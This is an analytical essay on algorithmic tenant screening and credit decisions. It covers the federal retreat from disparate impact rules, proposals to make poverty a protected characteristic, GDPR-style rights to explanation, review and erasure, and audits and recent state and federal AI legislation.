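The federal government has moved against disparate impact liability. Executive Order 14281 directs agencies to eliminate it as far as possible, according to Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026). In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to repeal its disparate impact regulations and leave the matter to the courts. Those regulations date from 2013 and include the procedure for deciding who must prove what (HUD, 2026).

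Disparate impact claims in housing would survive a repeal, because the Supreme Court upheld them under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. But courts would lose a shared test, and they already differ over how strictly to apply the 2015 decision. The Second Circuit cites several appeals courts that require "robust causality", meaning more than a statistical gap between groups. Without a shared test, renters' chances in court could depend even more on where they live.

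HUD's advice to landlords has also changed. In 2016 it warned that blanket bans on tenants with criminal records discriminate against people of color, and told landlords to assess applicants individually and disregard arrests without a conviction. In its 2024 guidance on screening services, HUD also advised landlords to choose services that monitor for unjustified discriminatory effects and let applicants correct mistakes. The 2024 guidance is no longer on HUD's website, and Gilman concludes that the Trump administration appears to have withdrawn it. Such guidance never bound landlords, but tenants' lawyers could cite it as a standard.

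The CFPB has gone further on credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in all kinds of lending, and for decades the regulation implementing it recognized disparate impact. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing that language, and it adopted the change on April 22, 2026, effective July 21. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), this was the first time in nearly fifty years that the government's regulation had denied that ECOA authorizes disparate-impact claims. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and did not change the proposal. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) also objects that the rule weakens the ban on discouraging people from applying and practically eliminates for-profit lenders' special programs for underserved groups.

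The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations sued over the rule on May 27, arguing that the CFPB had exceeded its authority, as Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reported. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, are firms that help lenders check for discrimination, so the rule also threatens their business. The suit did not ask for a preliminary injunction, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*. Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the statute (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026).

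The change matters most for credit cards, car loans and other borrowing unrelated to housing, because mortgage applicants can still bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home financing.

A separate part of ECOA requires lenders to explain a refusal. In 2023 the CFPB advised lenders that they must give accurate and specific reasons even when an algorithm made the decision, and it later added that the law has no exception for new technology. None of the 2026 rule's three main changes concerns this duty, but lenders may find it hard to fulfill. In a survey Gilman cites, almost 70% of technology executives in financial services could not explain how their AI systems reached particular predictions. Even a specific reason is of limited help to an applicant, since "insufficient credit history" may be both true and the result of past exclusion.

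States can fill part of the gap. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections in housing and lending, according to NFHA (2026). Applicants in other states may have to rely on private lawsuits.

### Poverty as a protected characteristic

Even a strong disparate impact rule would protect people only as members of groups the law already recognizes. A white tenant refused for being poor generally has no claim, and a Black tenant refused for the same reason has to show a racial effect. In *Expanding Civil Rights to Combat Digital Discrimination on the Basis of Poverty*, Gilman (2022) proposes to close this gap by making low socioeconomic status a protected characteristic.

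The Constitution gives poor people little protection, because the Supreme Court does not regard poverty as an immutable characteristic deserving special protection. A law that disadvantages them therefore needs only a rational basis. Gilman also writes that civil rights statutes do not protect the poor. This is broadly right but overlooks partial protections. ECOA forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants because their income comes from public assistance, and some states, including Massachusetts, prohibit landlords from rejecting tenants for using housing vouchers.

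Gilman proposes adding socioeconomic status to new laws on digital civil rights, data privacy and algorithmic accountability, which is narrower than a general ban on treating poor people differently. *Socioeconomic Status Discrimination*, a 2018 article in the Virginia Law Review, argues for adding it to existing discrimination laws on housing, credit, employment, education, voting and public accommodations. Gilman's proposal would cover a tenant-screening algorithm but perhaps not a landlord who turned away the same applicant after reading a paper form. Its appeal is partly practical, since Congress and the states were already considering new laws on algorithms.

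Lenders and landlords can object that income, unlike race, is a legitimate consideration because it bears directly on whether someone can pay. Federal law requires mortgage lenders to check that borrowers can afford their loans. If a law treated every refusal for low income as discrimination, lenders would have to make loans they expected to fail, and borrowers who defaulted could end up worse off than if they had been refused.

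That is a good reason to let landlords and lenders compare income with the rent or the loan payment, but it does not justify every use of data about poverty. Louis's voucher covered part of the rent, so her credit history was less useful for judging the landlord's risk than it would be for a tenant paying the full amount. The objection is also weak where companies use data to find poor people and sell them high-interest loans or places at for-profit colleges, two of the practices Gilman wants to restrict. These companies are seeking out financially vulnerable customers, not avoiding them as bad risks.

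The hardest cases lie between these examples. A credit score can reflect poverty and also predict missed payments, and under a disparate impact test for poverty, a lender could defend the score by showing that it predicts them. The applicant would then need to identify another measure that predicts repayment about as well but excludes fewer poor people. Rent history is promising for people who have always paid on time, but it would not help those who fell behind because they had too little money. The proposal would work for them only if lawmakers required businesses to accept some additional risk or paid businesses to do so, as a voucher does.

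## Gilman's proposals for privacy law and oversight of algorithms

Even if the law banned discrimination against poor people, rejected applicants would still have to find out what had counted against them. Gilman therefore also wants to change privacy law. Some proposals would give individuals rights against the companies that hold their data, and others would require companies and regulators to check automated systems before anyone complains.

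The fullest account is by Gilman, in *Five Privacy Principles (from the GDPR) the United States Should Adopt* (2020). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the privacy law that has applied in the European Union since May 2018. American companies can generally collect personal data unless a specific law forbids it, while companies under the GDPR need a legal basis, such as the person's consent. Gilman would adopt five of its principles:

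1. a right to an explanation of automated decisions
2. a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated profiling
3. a right to be forgotten, which means having personal data erased
4. public participation in decisions about data systems
5. strong implementation and enforcement

Individuals would invoke the rights to explanation, human review and erasure themselves. Participation and enforcement depend mainly on companies and public authorities.

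### Explanations and human review

American lenders must already give reasons for refusing credit, and they typically choose them from a checklist of 24, which includes "temporary or irregular employment". Gilman, following the scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, calls such a notice an outcome-based explanation because it identifies the facts behind one decision. It does not show applicants how a factor lowered their score. One person's notice also cannot show whether the model rejects some groups more often than others. That requires a logic-based explanation of how the whole system works.

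The GDPR requires companies to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to guidance from an EU advisory body, this covers the categories of data, their relevance, how the company builds a profile and how it uses the profile in the decision, but not the mathematics. Under this rule, Fuller, the renter whose refusal form had only the words "credit history" highlighted, could have learned which parts of that history mattered.

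An explanation would also help Fuller's lawyer. Plaintiffs need some basis for believing a company did wrong before they file a lawsuit, but they can demand its internal documents only after filing. Gilman points out that a right to an explanation would provide the information earlier, without the cost of a lawsuit.

Gilman concedes that most people want a favorable decision, or advice on how to get one, more than they want to learn how machine learning works. She therefore recommends giving applicants explanations and separately giving regulators and independent experts access to test the model.

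The right to human review comes from Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions with legal or "similarly significant" effects. Companies can still automate a decision if a contract requires it, a law permits it or the person explicitly consents, but there must be safeguards, usually including the chance to contest the result with a human reviewer. A rejected rental applicant could ask the reviewer to consider a housing voucher or years of rent paid on time.

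How much the rule helps depends on what counts as human involvement. Gilman describes a personnel employee who prints out the applications that scored above a threshold and schedules interviews with those applicants, and does not consider this meaningful review. By the same reasoning, a leasing agent who always follows a screening company's recommendation would not satisfy the rule. People also tend to trust a computer's output too much, so even a real reviewer may just confirm the score.

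When Gilman wrote, it was unclear how broadly Article 22 applied. The EU's Court of Justice answered part of the question in December 2023, in a case where the German credit bureau SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. American screening companies make the same argument as SCHUFA, and it helped CoreLogic defeat Carmen Arroyo's claim. A rule like the European one would give renters such as Mary Louis a right against both the company that calculated the score and the landlord who relied on it.

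### Erasing old records

Gilman's case for erasure starts with the fact that poverty is usually temporary. Almost half of all spells of poverty in the United States end within a year and 70% end within three years, but an eviction filing can remain on a tenant screening report for seven years. In a 2019 op-ed for The Conversation, Gilman described erasure as a "clean data slate" for people whose finances have improved.

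The European right is narrower than that phrase suggests. It grew out of a 2014 case in which a Spanish man objected that Google searches for his name led to notices about an old debt. The Court of Justice held that search engines must remove such links when a person's privacy outweighs the public's interest in the information. The newspaper that had published the notices could keep them online. Companies can also refuse under the GDPR to erase data they still have lawful grounds to keep.

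Gilman's main example is an expunged criminal record that a data broker still sells. A right to erasure would let people demand that the broker delete its copy. In a second SCHUFA ruling in December 2023, the Court of Justice applied a similar principle to debt. Germany's public register deleted the record of a bankrupt person's release from debt after six months, but credit bureaus kept it for three years. The court held that the bureaus could not keep the record longer than the register did.

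People would still have to find every company that held a copy. California's Delete Act of 2023 lets people send a single deletion request to all registered data brokers, who had to start processing these requests in August 2026. But the law exempts data covered by the FCRA, so it does not remove that data from tenant-screening reports.

Some critics argue that a right to be forgotten would violate the First Amendment. The legal scholar Jeffrey Rosen called it "the biggest threat to free speech on the Internet". Gilman replies that American law already limits what companies may disclose about health and finances, and she would exempt journalism. Her reply is good for a broker's private files but weaker for public court records, which Americans have traditionally been free to repeat.

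Chile introduced a much broader kind of erasure in 2012, when a new law made its credit bureaus stop reporting the defaults of 2.8 million people, about 21% of adults. In *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018) used bank records to estimate how the change altered lenders' predictions, then compared borrowing before and after.

People who looked safer without the deleted records borrowed 11.8% more. People who now looked riskier, because lenders could no longer distinguish them from similar people who had defaulted, borrowed 6.4% less. Total borrowing fell by 3.5%. Predicted risk changed most for poorer people with short credit histories, whether or not they had defaulted. Much of the harm from helping poor defaulters therefore fell on poor people who had paid their debts.

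The Chilean result is strong evidence against deleting recent defaults wholesale. It is weaker evidence against Gilman's proposal for a "narrowly tailored" right focused on criminal records. An expunged arrest probably does little to predict whether someone will repay a loan, so lenders would lose less by not seeing it. The difficult cases are accurate, fairly recent records of unpaid rent or loans, where the Chilean result raises the same concern as the Minneapolis experiment on tenant screening.

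A related objection is that missing data can also exclude people. Gillian Diebold calls this the "data divide" in an op-ed summarized by ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank. She argues that policymakers focus too much on the risks of collecting data, and that people and communities lose opportunities when little data exists about them. Credit invisible adults are an obvious example.

Gilman and Rebecca Green had already written about this problem in "The Surveillance Gap" (2018), whose subtitle refers to "the harms of extreme privacy and data marginalization". The two positions are compatible if people can decide which data to add and which to remove. A renter might want a screening company to count on-time rent and delete a dismissed eviction case. But none of the five principles requires a company to collect favorable information, so they would do little for people with no file.

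### The privacy bills of 2019

Gilman made these proposals while Congress was considering comprehensive privacy legislation. In late 2019, Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator from Washington, and Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, put forward competing bills. Gilman responded in *Let's enact a privacy law that advances economic justice*, published in The Hill on December 9.

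Gilman thought either bill would improve on existing law but preferred Cantwell's, which limited the use of sensitive data, banned algorithmic discrimination and required companies to assess their algorithms for bias. Unlike the GDPR, the bill did not give the people affected a say in those assessments. Both bills covered only private businesses. Gilman wanted privacy law eventually to cover government agencies and employers too, because many poor people depend on public benefits and work under close electronic monitoring.

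In the op-ed, Gilman also called for rights to explanation, human review and deletion, and noted that no pending bill contained every measure she listed. The parties disagreed mainly over a private right of action, which lets individuals sue and which Democrats supported and Republicans opposed. Gilman sided with the Democrats, arguing that "rights without remedies are meaningless".

Neither bill became law. Gilman considered California's privacy act the strongest in the country, but found that it lacked rights to explanation and human review and allowed individuals to sue only over data breaches. California has since filled part of the gap with regulations that its privacy agency adopted in 2025. Businesses that use automated systems to make important decisions, including those on housing and loans, have until January 2027 to start giving people notice and information about how the systems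 work. The act's exemption for consumer reports again limits how much these rules can help rejected rental applicants.

The GDPR depends less on lawsuits, because each country has a data protection authority that can investigate complaints, audit companies and stop unlawful processing. For the worst violations, it can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Advocacy groups can also bring cases on people's behalf. A refused tenant could complain to the regulator or turn to an advocacy group instead of hiring a lawyer. That option would matter more in the United States now that the Second Circuit has dismissed the Connecticut housing center's claim against CoreLogic.

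### Audits and impact assessments

Individual rights still rely on the person who was refused to challenge the decision, and many people never learn that an algorithm was involved. Gilman therefore also proposes audits by regulators and independent experts, who would look for errors and unequal effects across all the people a system evaluates. Before a landlord uses a score, an audit could find that it undervalues housing vouchers, which a single applicant could not easily discover.

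The GDPR has a related tool, the data protection impact assessment. Before starting high-risk processing, a company must describe what it intends to do and why, assess whether the processing is necessary and what risks it poses to people, and explain how it will reduce those risks. Gilman proposes that companies and government agencies in the United States write and publish such assessments.

The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that Representative Yvette Clarke and others introduced in 2019, would have partly done this. Scientific American describes it as requiring companies to assess "high-risk automated decision systems" that use personal information, with review by the FTC. An opinion piece, BloombergQuint's *Yes, Government Should Regulate Automated Decision-Making*, welcomed the idea that companies would have to show that new algorithms were fair and accurate before using them.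 Its author runs a company that audits algorithms and so would gain business from such a law. The piece makes the bill sound stricter than it was, because the bill required assessments but not advance government permission.

In an article in the Administrative Law Review, Andrew Tutt calls for a federal agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Companies could not sell certain complex and dangerous algorithms until the agency found them safe and effective for their intended use. Tutt argues that criminal law and lawsuits for damages will not be enough to prevent harm from these algorithms.

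Opponents say
 these rules would stifle innovation. The Federalist Society's *The Coming Onslaught of “Algorithmic Fairness” Regulations* warns that such rules would treat new algorithms as "guilty until proven innocent". It adds that because an algorithm is any set of instructions for a computer, a broad law could cover ordinary software throughout the economy. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* makes a similar case against licensing and approval before release.

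These objections apply more to Tutt's plan than to Gilman's, since under hers a company that has completed an impact assessment can usually go ahead. The worry about broad definitions is reasonable, but limiting the rules to advanced AI would not solve it, because a landlord can also reject someone based on a simple score. It makes more sense to define the rules by the type of decision, such as a refusal of housing or credit.

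Gilman plays down the cost, writing in The Hill that American technology companies already comply with the GDPR for their European customers and "the sky has not fallen". That is true of the largest companies, but it is weak evidence about smaller ones. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, estimated that the GDPR drove about a third of the apps out of Google's store and halved the arrival of new ones. Some of those apps may have been of little value, and tenant screening is a different business. Still, the cost of an audit would weigh more on a small screening firm than on Equifax.

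Companies also object that audits and explanations would expose trade secrets. Gilman discusses Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin defendant who wanted to examine COMPAS, the software that had assessed his risk of committing another crime. In 2016 the state's supreme court let the code remain secret, partly because the judge had not relied on the score alone. Audits offer a compromise, since an expert can test a system without publishing its code. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in February 2025, when it ruled on the case of a customer refused a cheap phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to a comprehensible explanation. A company claiming trade secrets must show the disputed information to the court or regulator, which then decides how much to disclose.

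Audits and assessments are less certain to work well in practice. Fortune (2024) reported that Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, considered that year's state bills a step forward but was unsure how well impact assessments would catch bias. In California, Workday and Microsoft supported a revised bill after its sponsor dropped a requirement that companies routinely submit their assessments to the state. Such concessions make a law easier to pass but give regulators less chance to notice a poor assessment.

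New York City's law on hiring software shows another weakness, because it lets employers judge whether their software is covered. Since 2023, the law has required employers that use AI systems in employment decisions to have an annual bias audit, publish information about the results and notify applicants. EPIC, a privacy group, says the law shows why clear definitions matter. Researchers from Cornell, Data & Society and Consumer Reports checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, since employers decide for themselves whether it applies. A tenant-screening law with the same loophole would probably produce few audits, particularly as landlords can say that they make the final decision themselves.

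### Giving affected people a say

Gilman wants the people these systems evaluate to help shape them. Her May 2019 JURIST op-ed, *Voices of the Poor Must Be Heard in the Data Privacy Debate*, opens with the tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers, a rent-stabilized building in Brooklyn where the landlord planned to replace key fobs with facial recognition. The tenants, mostly women of color, objected that they should not have to give up biometric data to enter their own homes. Gilman uses their protest to answer the argument that privacy technology is too complicated for the public. The landlord abandoned the plan later that year.

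The GDPR requires companies preparing an impact assessment to seek the views of the people affected only "where appropriate", a phrase the law does not define. American environmental and land-use laws have long required more, and Gilman draws on that experience. Her article on the GDPR uses a "ladder" devised by Sherry Arnstein in 1969, which ranks participation by how much power it gives citizens. On the lowest rungs, officials merely talk at people. Consultation is higher, but officials can still ignore what they hear. At the top, citizens control the decision.

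In Data & Society's *Databite No. 155*, a talk about the 2023 policy brief *Democratizing AI*, Gilman sets a high standard for participation, defining it as influence over a system's design and deployment, "including decision-making power". The brief (Gilman, 2023) recommends involving the public throughout the life of an AI system, helping communities build the capacity to take part, and making participation mandatory.

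Voluntary efforts have fallen well short of this. *Going public* (2023), a study of commercial AI labs, found that the labs took a piecemeal approach to participation, which gave participants no power over decisions and had little lasting effect on the labs. Companies worried about exploiting participants and had no incentive to be open about involving them. The finding supports Gilman's case for a legal requirement, although a law could also produce superficial consultations. Gilman warns that these can make an unfair result harder to challenge, because the community appears to have endorsed it.

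In October 2022, Gilman spoke on a panel about trustworthy AI at a field hearing of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advised the president. CAIDP, an AI policy advocacy group, complained about the committee's lack of openness, saying it was failing to comply with the federal law on advisory committees.

Participation also takes time and money, but Gilman expects better decisions to make up for this in the long run. It would not help a tenant who needs an apartment this month, but it would be useful earlier, if renters with vouchers could tell a company like SafeRent that its score overlooked a guaranteed source of rent. A company that screens tenants nationwide would still have to decide which renters to ask.

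### Federal and state action since 2022

The White House adopted several of these ideas in its October 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Its five principles were safe and effective systems, protection against algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. It also recommended testing systems before use and consulting affected communities. But the Blueprint was only guidance and gave rejected applicants no right to sue. It is now an archived document of the Biden administration.

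Congress has not made such principles binding. Sponsors reintroduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act several times after 2019 but did not get it passed. A newer bill, the AI Civil Rights Act, would combine individual rights with public oversight. According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *AI + Tenant Screening* (2026), it would prohibit AI tools that use people's data to discriminate, require testing and transparency, and let people harmed by these systems sue. The bill had not become law when the group described it in March 2026.

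Colorado went further than Congress. Its AI law, as passed in May 2024, required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, including those on housing and lending. Businesses using such systems had to assess them every year and give refused applicants reasons, a chance to correct their data and, where feasible, an appeal to a human. Only the state attorney general could enforce the law, so it did not allow the private lawsuits Gilman wants. After objections from industry, legislators in August 2025 postponed its start from February to June 2026, which gave them another session to rewrite it.

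State laws of this kind also face federal opposition. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. But that December, President Trump signed an executive order that criticized Colorado's law by name, told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and called for federal legislation to override many of them. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the outcome depends on Congress and the courts. Older state laws against housing discrimination are less exposed to these challenges because they apply whether or not a landlord uses an algorithm.
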